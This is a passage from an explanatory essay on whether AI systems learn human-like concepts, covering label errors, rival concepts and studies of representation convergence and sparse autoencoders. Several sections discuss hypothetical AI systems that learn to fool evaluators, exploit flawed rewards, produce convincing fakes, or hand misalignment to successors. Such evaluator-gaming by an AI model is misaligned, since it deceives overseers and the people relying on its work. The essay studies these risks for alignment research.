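bits per label. The rival therefore gives the shorter overall account of the labels once their number exceeds

m = K / h

With 1% of the labels wrong, h is about 0.08. If K is 200, for illustration, the rival overtakes "tree" after about 2,500 labels. "Tree" is still ahead by about 120 bits at 1,000 labels, but behind by about 600 at 10,000. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% only delays the change to about 17,500 labels. If the AI already has a good model of the staff, so that K is only 20, the rival overtakes "tree" after about 250 labels at a 1% error rate.

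This reverses the conclusion of the earlier calculation, in which every label was correct. It is also why the window described in *Alignment By Default* may close.

The mistakes have to be predictable. If the staff had pressed the wrong key at random 100 times, a model of what they can recognise would not help. But a more capable AI can predict more kinds of mistake. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky imagines training an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person sets out objects, and another presses a button when they see a strawberry. The strawberry affects what the second person sees, which affects what they believe, which affects whether they press the button. A concept from later in this chain can take account of everything earlier, so it fits the labels better. If the second person slips on a banana peel and presses the button by accident, only a concept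 that includes the state of the floor can explain the label. For an AI that understands the whole chain, the concept that fits best is "whatever gets the button pressed".

An AI might not understand the chain until late in its development. It could learn about strawberries first and human psychology much later, in which case the rival would start to fit better only after the AI had passed its early tests.

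The AI also cannot safely settle the matter by experiment. If it makes a plastic strawberry and the person presses the button, the result seems to confirm that plastic strawberries count. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could describe the possible meanings and ask which one people intend before making anything. Another approach would forbid the AI from using its model of the person to explain the labels. But the same information might reappear as a very complicated property of the strawberry that happens to match what the person would accept.

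Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that an AI can learn to predict, every "robustly capable" AI will simulate the evaluator. This follows quite directly from their definition of robustly capable, which requires the AI to earn the highest possible reward in every situation. An AI that didn't copy the mistakes would earn less, so it wouldn't qualify.

Real training might not reach that point. A commenter on *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* objected that a flawed reward doesn't automatically select an AI that exploits the flaw. Rewards strengthen whatever processes in the network led to the rewarded action. If an AI has never tried to fool its evaluators, no reward has strengthened a habit of fooling them. This is a good objection to the idea that every loophole in a reward will shape the AI, but it has less force for the forestry agency's photographs,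 because the disguised masts are already in the data and each one favours the rival concept. Even then, an AI could learn to predict the staff's mistakes without making their approval its goal.

People can also reduce the number of mistakes. Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways:

- Penalise an answer only when people are confident that another answer is clearly better. The staff could then leave a doubtful photograph unmarked.
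- Train another AI to point out how a label might be wrong, for example by noting that a "pine" has cables running into its base.
- Find ways to learn from fewer examples. A reporter that needs only 10,000 can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000.
- Look for the few examples that do most to favour the human simulator, then check or discard them.

They regard mistakes in the data as a less fundamental obstacle than the tie between the two reporters when the data are perfect. The photograph example partly supports this. If "tree" starts with a 200-bit advantage, careful labelling can preserve it for a long time, but without that advantage, labelling can at best preserve the tie.

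### Imitation diamonds and imitation people

The other rival, outward appearance, comes from Wentworth's own account of abstraction. If an abstraction keeps only the information that is relevant far away, it might leave out what things are like inside. Someone who sees a nail across a room notices that it is long, grey and pointed. The iron matters only through the nail's colour and weight, which some other mixture of metals might share. One critic concluded that it would be bad for alignment if Wentworth were right.

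Suppose developers reward an AI for obtaining diamonds, look inside it, and find that it values its own concept of a diamond. If that concept means "hard, shiny and dense", the AI will make whatever hard, shiny, dense material is easiest to produce. The critic's more worrying example is an AI that values happy people. It might fill the universe with simple programs that talk and act like happy people but have no experiences.

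Wentworth replied that "far away" doesn't mean "visible from outside". The DNA of a tree species is hidden inside its cells, but trees of that species carry roughly the same sequence even when hundreds of miles apart. They inherited it from common ancestors, so the information travelled through time from inside one tree to inside another. The sequence is also the same in different cells of one tree, and persists for a long time in a single strand. Biologists had a concept of a species' DNA sequence well before they could read one in full.

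This is a convincing answer for diamonds. Carbon atoms are bonded in the same pattern throughout a diamond, and in every other diamond. A small piece is therefore enough to work out the pattern in the rest, which makes the pattern redundant in the sense that natural latents require. Under Wentworth's theory, an AI has good reason to include the pattern in its concept of diamond.

But an AI may also have a concept of "hard, shiny and dense", since it is useful for predicting what people will buy. If the people who give the rewards judge diamonds by looking at them, their rewards will fit this concept at least as well as the one based on what diamonds are made of. The DNA reply shows that a natural concept can include what is inside a thing, but it gives no reason to expect that training will select that concept when the rewards depend on the outside.

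People are a harder case than diamonds. Human brains share many features, including neurons, blood vessels and whatever produces experience, so all of these could belong to a natural concept of a person. But the fact that brains share these features doesn't show which ones matter. An AI with too loose a concept might count a program that has no experiences as a person, while one with too strict a concept might exclude a digital person who does have them.

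Another reader rejected the whole worry, arguing that something that behaves like a diamond in every way is a diamond for all practical purposes. The reader added that caring about inner differences with no outward effects would mean accepting that there could be zombies, the philosophers' name for beings that are just like people but have no experiences. This may be right about imitations that match the original under every possible test. But the critic's imitations would not have to match it that closely. Even if a brain scan could expose them, an AI whose concept of a person covers only appearance and behaviour would still count them as people.

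### How hard the AI optimises

These rival concepts, like Steiner's, do the most damage when the AI searches for the best plan, especially when fakes are easier to produce than the real thing. Growing a forest takes decades, but a factory could make papier-mâché trees in a few weeks.

Suppose that one possible plan in 100,000 would fool the forestry staff, and that such a plan always comes out ahead because it is so cheap. If the AI considers k plans at random, the chance that at least one of them would fool the staff is

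1 − (1 − 0.00001)^k

For 10 plans this is 0.01%, for 1,000 it is about 1%, and for a million it is more than 99.99%. The AI's concept is equally accurate in all three cases. If the AI searches widely enough, it will find plans on which its concept and the intended one differ, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

An AI could therefore be safe with a slightly wrong concept if it optimises weakly, or if the real thing is easier to get than a fake. A household robot whose goal is to put a strawberry on a pedestal will probably buy a real one, because a shop is nearby and a convincing plastic strawberry is hard to make. Yudkowsky mentions a deliberately cautious AI that sticks to plans closely resembling the approved examples, down to buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. This would rule out most fakes, but also any new way of doing the job.

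In the discussion of *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, one reader suggested that an AI might only need to be honest and corrigible enough to help people build its successor. Ordinary, fallible human concepts of honesty and corrigibility might be good enough for that if the AI didn't optimise very hard. The author found this plausible and said the essay's argument was aimed at far more capable systems. Wentworth similarly expected alignment by default to fail if an AI found the true optimum of its training objective, but thought that a model of human values might serve as the AI's working target under weak optimisation.

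In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth warns that handing the problem to a successor has its own risk, because small alignment errors may grow as each system designs the next. For example, an AI that aims to look helpful would tend to design a successor that is even better at looking helpful. The first AI might be too weak to fake helpfulness well, so its error would do little harm, but it could pass that error to a successor strong enough to do so.

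## Whether AI systems and humans form the same concepts

People who object that an AI will have rival concepts assume that it will have the intended concept too. Some sceptics doubt this because they expect AI systems to share few concepts with people. Researchers have tested part of this by comparing neural networks with one another and with human judgements. So far they have found much more agreement about broad categories than about finer distinctions.

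### Different senses and different aims

Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds are alike, not because the world favours those concepts. If two systems are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, only the first will form the concept "blue". A tarantula would not form the concept of Bulgaria even if it were given lectures on Bulgarian history.

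Harwood's main example is a game on a grid of 36 pixels, six by six, each black or white. A program moves a cursor around the grid and can flip the pixel under it. System A earns a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. If its program has to be short, it will probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" rather than store a separate rule for every pixel. System B has the same limits, but earns points for black pixels in the central four-by-four square and white pixels around the rim. It will probably form the concepts "middle" and "rim" instead. "Top half" is no use to B, because B's highest-scoring grid has 8 black pixels among the 18 in each half.

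Harwood concludes that two systems will share concepts only if they have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. With so many conditions, the natural abstractions hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

The main reply in the discussion accepted only one of these conditions, similar surroundings. It argued that differences in senses matter less as minds become more capable. People can't see radio waves, but they developed a concept of them anyway. Another commenter mentioned deafblind people who learn to follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face. According to the main reply, goals also matter less for capable systems, because a system with broad abilities will need nearly all the natural abstractions in its environment unless it uses vastly more computing power or data. Weaker systems might use different subsets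 of these abstractions.

By this standard, the pixel game is too simple to be a good test. One reader also changed the game by putting both systems on the same board. System A then needs the concepts "middle" and "rim" to predict what B will do next. Similarly, an AI that deals with people needs concepts for their aims, whether or not it shares those aims.

Harwood had partly anticipated this with the example of honeybees, which dance to show one another where to find nectar. People can understand the dance only because some of them cared enough to study it for years. This is a fair point about minds in general, but it applies less to language models, because developers train them to predict what people write.

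The main reply also said that the hypothesis would be false if highly capable, general-purpose systems with different goals or constraints used different concepts in the same environment. A defender could still say that any system with unusual concepts wasn't general enough. Harwood passes on a suggestion to make the claim more precise by measuring how much two systems' goals must differ before their concepts differ by a given amount. Concepts could then count as natural if only systems with very strange goals used different ones.

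### An AI that models the world as quantum fields

Yudkowsky once wrote that an AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale", though he later described a milder view. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth illustrated the extreme version of this view with an AI that represents everything as quantum fields, the basic entities of particle physics. Like his molecule-by-molecule simulation, this AI would predict people very well without using any of their concepts.

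One participant thought such an AI could surely work out human concepts when it needed them, just as a physicist who knows relativity can answer a school mechanics question without using relativity. Wentworth, who was defending a view he thinks is probably wrong, replied that the AI would have no reason to. To pass an exam, it could simulate the examiner as a physical system and write whatever leads to a high mark, without having to consider what the questions mean.

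Another participant explained how this could go wrong after training. If developers train the AI to match a philosopher's judgements, it might learn to predict, in terms of quantum fields, the sound waves in one part of the philosopher's room. This gives the right answers as long as the philosopher is there to speak. After the philosopher leaves, the AI can still predict the sound waves in that patch of air, but they no longer have anything to do with philosophy.

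No real AI could work like the one in the quantum example, because an exact description of 300 two-state particles can require 2^300 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real networks have limited capacity and must summarise, so the example is not evidence about which concepts they will use.

A third participant expected a limited network to represent even the values that people hold but fail to live up to. Knowing the correct answer to a math problem helps a teacher predict students' mistakes. Similarly, people often try to describe what they would value if they were more consistent, and a network could predict their descriptions more easily if it represented those values. A critic replied that there may be no correct answer about values, because neither what people think they want nor what they would endorse if they were wiser gives coherent guidance in very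 unfamiliar situations.

### Networks that stop at the first solution

Steiner has raised a problem closer to existing technology, that a network may never learn a natural abstraction because it has already found another way to get the right answers.

Suppose that the forestry agency took all its photographs of trees in autumn, with fallen leaves on the ground. A network could label them correctly by looking for the leaves. With the usual training method for yes-or-no labels, the size of the correction after each photograph is proportional to

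1 − p

where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A network that is guessing has p = 0.5. Once the leaves have brought p up to 0.99, the correction is 50 times smaller, so there is very little pressure to learn about trunks and branches as well. Which solution a network finds first depends partly on its random starting point. Two networks could therefore learn different concepts from the same photographs.

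Developers can reduce the problem by making a network explore more, but a network that finds a better method may lose the earlier one. Steiner also doubts that a perfectly thorough search would be desirable, since it might find strange solutions that exploit flaws in the training.

Steiner distinguishes concepts that are useful to a network from those it can't do without. Researchers can easily tell whether a network has learned an indispensable concept, because the network fails at its task without it. But he suspects that the indispensable concepts are very basic, such as "discrete object", and that "human values" is only useful. One reply suggested an intermediate standard, that a concept is natural if systems that improve through small local changes tend to converge on it. Training improves neural networks through roughly such changes, so comparing separately trained networks is a reasonable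 way to look for evidence.

### Measuring agreement between networks

The best-known evidence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data.

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. Researchers can compare two networks by checking which inputs have similar representations in each. They usually can't compare the lists number by number, because the lists may differ in length and the same position may mean different things in each network.

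Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each picture, they found the ten others whose representations in the vision model were closest to it, then did the same for its caption in the language model. If a lighthouse has three of the same neighbours in both lists, it scores 3/10. The overall score is the average for all n pictures:

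score = (1/n) · Σ |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

Here k, the number of neighbours, is ten, and the bars denote the number of neighbours that appear in both lists for picture i. Each model has many layers with different representations, so the researchers compared every pair of layers and kept the highest score.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were also more alike. Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for this:

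- Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few.
- Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation.
- Training favours simple solutions, especially in large networks.

The scores were low in absolute terms. The highest between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, meaning that their lists of ten neighbours had fewer than two in common on average. Random lists would score about 0.01 (10/1,023), so that pair agreed about 16 times as often as expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 was mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

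### Why pictures and words might lead to the same place

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. For two events a and b, let

K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

This measures how much more often a and b occur close together than they would if they were unrelated. If 100 of 1,000 scenes contain red and 50 contain orange, they would occur together in 5 scenes on average by chance. If they occur together in 20, the ratio is 4 and K is log 4.

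Some networks learn by trying to tell which observations occurred close together. Huh and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the best representation for this task makes the similarity between two observations equal to their pointwise mutual information plus a constant. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how many times more often two observations occur together than they would by chance. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, then two pictures occur together as often as the events they show, and the same is true of two descriptions. Under these conditions, a network that learns from pictures and another that learns from words will therefore end up with the same pattern of similarities.

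One picture can have many descriptions, and pictures and words carry different information. For example, a photograph can't fully express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and words can't fully convey a total solar eclipse. Huh and colleagues expect networks trained on two kinds of data to agree only as far as the data share information. They found that longer, more detailed captions produced more agreement.

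"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" uses colour as a simple test of its argument. It counts how often different colours appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs, then places colours closer together the more often they co-occur relative to chance. A second arrangement comes from language models' representations of 20 colour words. Both roughly match the way people perceive colours, with similar colours close together.

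### Correcting for chance

A high similarity score can be partly an artifact of how researchers calculate it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger networks can appear more alike than they are.

Some measures compare the overall arrangement of all the inputs. With a limited number of inputs, two unrelated networks will score above zero on these measures, and the score rises as their representations get longer. Choosing the best-scoring pair of layers also raises the score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 40 layers each have 1,600, and the highest of 1,600 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

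To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs so that, for example, each picture is matched with the wrong caption. They repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers, for many different shuffles. They then set a real score to zero unless it is above a threshold that shuffled scores rarely exceed, and rescale higher scores so that perfect agreement still gets 1.

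After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of inputs disappeared. Vision and language models still matched significantly in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly notes that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when similarity is measured by shared neighbours.

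### Larger collections of pictures

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) investigates a problem with the neighbour score. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have few other vehicles to match, so two models can agree on its neighbours just because nothing more similar is available. In a collection of millions, the models may make sensible but different choices. The vision model may choose a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make of car.

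Koepke and colleagues compared one vision model with one language model on picture collections of different sizes. With ten nearest neighbours, the score fell from 0.135 for 1,024 pictures to 0.008 for 15 million. With only the nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Correcting for chance changes the scores by less than 0.01, so chance can't explain the fall.

Finding the same ten neighbours among 15 million pictures is a very demanding test, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the test isn't impossible. Agreement between vision and language models remained stable when the number of neighbours stayed at 1% of the collection, which is 150,000 neighbours for 15 million pictures. Agreement on this many neighbours shows that both models put cars with cars and birds with birds, but not that they arrange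 the cars in the same way.

Short captions usually omit details such as the angle of a car, which explains part of the difference. Koepke and colleagues therefore used an AI model to write longer captions for pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language models, but the benefit levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Even then, their agreement was 83 to 92% of that between two vision models on a measure dominated by the broadest differences between pictures, and only 51 to 58% on a measure that compares the full ordering of similarities.

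The researchers also reduced each model's representations to their strongest patterns of variation. Agreement between vision and language models was highest, at 0.75, when only three patterns remained, and fell to 0.55 as the finer patterns were added back. The arrangement of these finer patterns was consistent across models trained on the same kind of data, so they were not just noise.

Vision and language models also share some structure finer than categories, though they differ on much of the rest. When Koepke and colleagues compared only pictures of the same kind of object, the agreement between vision and language models was still 77 to 85% of the agreement between vision models.

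They also tested whether agreement had continued to rise with newer language models. The newer models' agreement with vision models levelled off when they measured ability by tests of reasoning and general knowledge, but the rise partly continued on two older measures of language ability. They used the same family of vision models throughout, so better ones might still allow more agreement.

These results weaken the claim that all capable networks are converging on one representation of reality. There is still good evidence that networks share broad categories, and some uses of the natural abstractions hypothesis require only that. But a rival concept usually differs from the intended one in its details. For example, a vision model and a language model may both separate trees from buildings, yet differ on whether to classify a phone mast disguised as a tree as a tree.

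### Translating without a dictionary

Another way to compare networks is to try to translate between them. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues did this for language models without giving the translator any examples of the same sentence in both models. This is like learning to translate between two languages from two libraries with no dictionary and no books in common.

The method trains one function F to turn the first model's representations into the second's, and another function G to turn them back. If x is a representation in the first model, then

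G(F(x)) ≈ x

should hold, so that nothing important is lost on the way. The translated representations must also be hard to tell apart from the second model's real ones.

These requirements don't guarantee a correct translation. If both models' representations formed perfect circles, any rotation of one circle onto the other would meet the requirements, and nearly all rotations would match the wrong sentences. The method can succeed only if the representations form irregular shapes that line up in just one way. Success is better evidence of shared structure than a high average score, because it shows that the structure is detailed enough to match individual items.

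The cause of the shared structure is less clear, since the language models all learned from text that people wrote, much of it from the same parts of the internet. Koepke and colleagues add that experiments in matching pictures to words without paired examples have used small, simple datasets, and argue that the results don't extend to realistic data.

### Comparing models with people

In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues directly compared AI models' concepts with people's, which none of the experiments above did. They gave the models sets of three objects and asked which was the odd one out. Given a hammer, a saw and a banana, for instance, most people would choose the banana. From a very large number of the models' choices, the researchers worked out a small set of dimensions that explained them. Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret, and the objects formed groups similar to those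 in human judgements.

Chen Shani and colleagues, also in 2025, compared language models with classic psychological data on how people sort things into categories. The models largely reproduced the broad categories, but their representations only weakly reflected people's finer judgements, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

This resembles the pattern that Koepke and colleagues found between vision and language models, but the comparisons are different enough that the causes may differ too. The odd-one-out results show only that a model can answer as people do. A model that learned from human text could predict people's answers without using the same concepts for anything else. People also don't all have the same concepts, which limits how closely any model could match them.

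### The world, the data or the design

Different networks might form the same concepts because the world favours those concepts, because the networks learned from similar data, or because they have similar designs. Only the first explanation would support the full natural abstractions hypothesis.

A critic of the hypothesis argues that shared data can explain most of what researchers have found so far. People choose what to photograph and write about, and they build cameras that record the colours human eyes can see. The internet contains many pictures of dogs and chairs, and a lot of text about them, because people care about them. A network that learned only from measurements of distant galaxies or folding proteins might form very different concepts. On this view, training on every scientific dataset as well would not remove the human influence, since people also chose what those instruments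 would measure.

Wentworth answers that some summaries depend on the physical system itself. In *The Plan*, he says that the same three quantities summarise a gas whether the observer is a human, a superintelligence or an alien. The critic replies that even physicists must choose how coarse a description to use. Wentworth's case still seems strong for a gas, which has so few useful quantities, but nobody has given a similar derivation for "chair" or "human values".

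The experiments rule out some simple explanations:

| Result | What it tells us |
|---|---|
| Vision models with different designs have similar representations | A single shared design can't be the whole explanation |
| Researchers can join part of a network trained on one photograph collection to part of a network trained on another, and the result still works well | The networks don't need to have seen the same photographs |
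| Counts of nearby pixels arrange colours much as language models do | The agreement about colour doesn't depend on both sides being neural networks |
| Vision and language models agree mainly about broad structure | The kind of data affects a network's finer concepts |

The colour result is especially useful because the arrangement from photographs came from simple counting, without a neural network. But people took the photographs and chose the colour words, so the result doesn't show whether the arrangement comes from the structure of the world or from the influence of human data. The other results have the same limitation.

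*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) tests networks that predict how a visual scene will change, which is closer to what Wentworth has in mind than matching pictures with captions. It reports evidence that such networks converge when they learn about the same environment, but also that their design limits how much they converge.

A better test would change the data and the design separately. Researchers could train three networks of the same design, one on tourists' photographs of a harbour, one on sonar recordings from that harbour, and one on readings from drifting buoys. If all three developed a concept of "ship", human choices about what to photograph could not be the reason. Researchers could then train networks of very different designs on the same data.

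The cause of this similarity matters less for an AI that will always learn mainly from human text and pictures, since shared data would be enough to give it many human concepts. It matters more if developers begin to rely on other training, such as trial and error in simulated worlds. Concepts that came from human data might then change or disappear, while concepts that the structure of the world leads learners to form should remain.

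Agreement between networks also doesn't show that they are right about the world, just as two students may give the same wrong answer because they used the same textbook. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations are similar but rejects the claim that they must therefore be approaching some deeper reality. Similar representations might be enough for alignment, since people need an AI to understand their concepts even where those concepts reflect human interests.

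### What a similarity score can't show about one concept

A similarity score is an average over many inputs, so a complete failure on the few that matter may barely lower it. Suppose two networks score 0.60 on 1,000 sentences, ten of which concern the difference between what Ruth wants and what she says she wants. If the networks shared no neighbours for those ten, the score would fall only to 0.594.

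The choice of test inputs matters too. "Tree" and "what the staff would call a tree" differed on only 100 of the forestry agency's 10,000 photographs. One network might represent the first concept and another the second, yet they could place nearly all the photographs the same way. Researchers would notice the difference only if they looked specifically at disguised phone masts and bare saplings.

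Even a perfect score doesn't show that two networks divide the world into the same concepts. Imagine that one network records the speed s and temperature t of many gears, measured on suitable scales. Another records the mixtures

(s + t)/√2 and (s − t)/√2

The distance between any two gears is the same in both networks, so every gear has the same neighbours and the score is 1. But only the first network has separate numbers for speed and temperature. Changing one number in the second network to raise the speed would also change the temperature, which would be a serious problem for retargeting.

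*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic problem that similarity between two networks' representations doesn't determine what those representations are about. Both networks may respond to something that happens to accompany trees in the test photographs, such as green light, without representing trees. The more ways representations can vary, the more coincidental matches researchers can expect to find. To learn what a representation stands for, they would need to study how the network uses it in different tasks.

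A low score can also be misleading. A vision model and a language model might both recognise every tree but arrange them differently. The vision model might place an oak near trees of the same shape, and the language model might place it near other trees used for furniture. The oak would then have few neighbours in common across the two models, which would lower the score even though both models had the concept that the forestry agency needs.

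## Whether concepts are separate or shade into one another

If natural concepts had wide gaps between them, a loosely worded instruction or a slightly misplaced edit would still pick out the intended one. Digital circuits tolerate small errors for the same reason. If a circuit treats anything near 5 volts as a one and anything near 0 volts as a zero, a signal of 4.8 volts does no harm, because no other valid value is close to it. If concepts shade into one another, every small error selects a slightly different concept. Steiner's objection doesn't require a continuum, but it is much weaker if the gaps are wide, because concepts close to the intended one cause far more trouble than a large number of distant ones.

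### The case for gaps

In an early exchange with a reader, Wentworth claimed that natural abstractions are discrete, meaning that none lies arbitrarily close to another. Two people may define "snow" slightly differently, but he doesn't think the brain stores the meanings of words as definitions. He expects their intuitive concepts to be either the same or clearly different.

He also gave the example of people who discovered under a microscope that wood is made of cells. They concluded that trees are made of cells, not that the things they had been calling trees were "cell-trees" and true trees were something else. On his account, the word "tree" already referred to something definite, and people could learn more about it without changing what they meant.

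His main evidence is that people, like the babies who learn "apple", need only one or a few examples to learn a word. This is good evidence that learners consider few candidate concepts, but weaker evidence that there are gaps between those concepts. Suppose a mother calls a dish a bowl if it is at least twice as wide as it is tall, while her son draws the line at 1.8 times. They will agree about nearly every dish and may never discover the difference. A few examples could bring the boy close to his mother's concept even if a continuous range of concepts lay between hers and his. *Avoiding Conflict* makes the related point that speakers can coordinate without agreeing on concepts, and notes that what people know about a word may vary with their expertise.

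### Speed, temperature and their mixtures

The patches of a spinning gear share its rotation speed ω and temperature T, but also every mixture of the two, such as ω · T. Claim 1b requires minds to use ω and T rather than the mixtures, and shared information alone can't explain why they would.

A better explanation is that mixtures are awkward to use. A gear that turns 10 times a second at 300 kelvin (27°C) and one that turns 12 times a second at 250 kelvin (−23°C) both have ω · T = 3,000. But the colder gear drives its neighbour 20% faster, so a mind that tracked only ω · T couldn't predict how fast the neighbour would turn. A mind that tracked both p = ω · T and q = ω / T could do it, because

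ω = √(p · q)

but it would need two quantities for a prediction that otherwise takes one.

This makes ω better than any of the mixtures, but only slightly better than the nearest ones. Between 250 and 300 kelvin, T^0.001 changes by only about 0.02%, so ω · T^0.001 is almost as good a guide to the neighbour's speed as ω itself. Usefulness peaks at ω and falls smoothly as temperature gets a larger share of the mixture, so a learner that keeps improving will end up very near ω. This is also a sensible way to understand the small ambiguity that Chan, Lang and Jenner allow. Different minds may settle on slightly different quantities near ω, but none of them will confuse speed with temperature.

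The reader who was discussing this with Wentworth suggested a way to find out which systems have such hills. If a mind can use only n bits to summarise a system, the summary captures more of what matters far away as n grows, and the improvement may come in steps or smoothly. For a gas, a few numbers capture nearly everything an observer can use, so every mind has the same place to stop. A summary of someone's values might instead get slightly better with each added detail, so that each mind has to decide what to leave out.

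The reader pointed out that goals affect this decision. The best lossless compression of a file doesn't depend on what its owner wants it for, but the best lossy compression does. Two minds with different goals might therefore form different summaries of the same person's values, and both could be good. Nobody seems to have measured such a curve for human values.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

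Most of the evidence about separate concepts inside networks comes from sparse autoencoders. Researchers use them because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. As a language model processes each word or piece of a word, its layers produce lists of numbers called activations, with 768 numbers per list in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activations that researchers hope stands for one concept.

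Let x be the list of activations. One half of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates f(x), which gives the strength of every feature. The other half, the decoder, adds up the features in those amounts to produce a reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f(x))

The term before the plus sign is the reconstruction error. S is a penalty for using many features at once, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. A design called TopK instead keeps only the k strongest features for each piece of text and sets the others to zero.

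Dictionary learning outputs a list of separate features whatever the network is like inside, so the list is not evidence that the network's concepts are separate. It is more informative to check whether the list stays the same when researchers change something that shouldn't matter, such as the dictionary size or training's random starting values.

### Larger dictionaries

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that features split as dictionaries grow. One of their features responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. Features can split like this and still be separate, just as "tree" divides into "oak" and "pine" without the two blending together.

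Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a large enough sparse autoencoder would find a network's true list of features. Such a list would be unique, complete and made of features that don't break down into simpler ones. They used eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for a small Google model.

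To test completeness, they moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If a feature improved the reconstruction, it contained information the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller autoencoder already had a similar feature, so the same information was added twice. They compared features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for features that point in the same direction and 0 for features at right angles. An autoencoder with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", but the closest feature in the 768-feature version had a similarity of only about 0.3. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller autoencoder.

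Other features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several features from the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a feature for every combination and activate only "blue square". Training rewards the autoencoder for using fewer features at a time, so it will tend to learn the combinations even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

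They then trained another autoencoder to break down the 49,152 features of an existing one into simpler parts. It represented each feature with about four parts from a list of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E, among others. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked out the original feature from five choices 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the original features.

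Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives the true list, so researchers should choose one to suit their task. They studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders. Their results count against a unique set of basic concepts, but natural abstractions don't have to be basic. Einstein is clearly distinct from Niels Bohr, even though both are described in terms of physics and fame. Breaking features into parts also doesn't show whether the network has a range of concepts between one feature and the next.

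### Different features from the same network

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders that differed only in their random initialization. Each had about 32,000 features and was trained on the same layer of a small language model, using the same text in the same order. They paired features across the two autoencoders to maximize overall similarity, and counted a pair as the same feature only if the encoder and the decoder both gave the same match, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this standard. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

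Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features made sense to people. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in another autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported that its training runs were robust to their starting values. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and a different design. In their own tests, separate runs agreed less when the dictionaries were larger, and autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty agreed more across runs than TopK ones.

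More training data helps, but slowly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For one design, only 2.2% of features closely matched those of the large-data autoencoder after 5 million tokens, rising to 28.9% after 50 million. By then the smaller one reconstructed the network's activations almost as well. Two dictionaries can therefore do much the same job with mostly different features. (The figure to compare 28.9% with is probably well below 100%, since Paulo and Belrose found that even autoencoders trained on exactly the same data disagree.)

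Ghosh and colleagues also prove that autoencoders trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree, provided that training approaches the best dictionary and that this dictionary is unique, apart from the order of its features, and clearly separated from every alternative. Because the proof assumes this separation between dictionaries, it can't be used to show that it exists in networks.

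### Features with holes in them

A feature can also appear to represent a clear concept but miss some of its members. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a feature in an autoencoder for a Google language model that responded to most words beginning with S but not to "short". The autoencoder had a separate feature for "short", which also represented the word's first letter in place of the S feature. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

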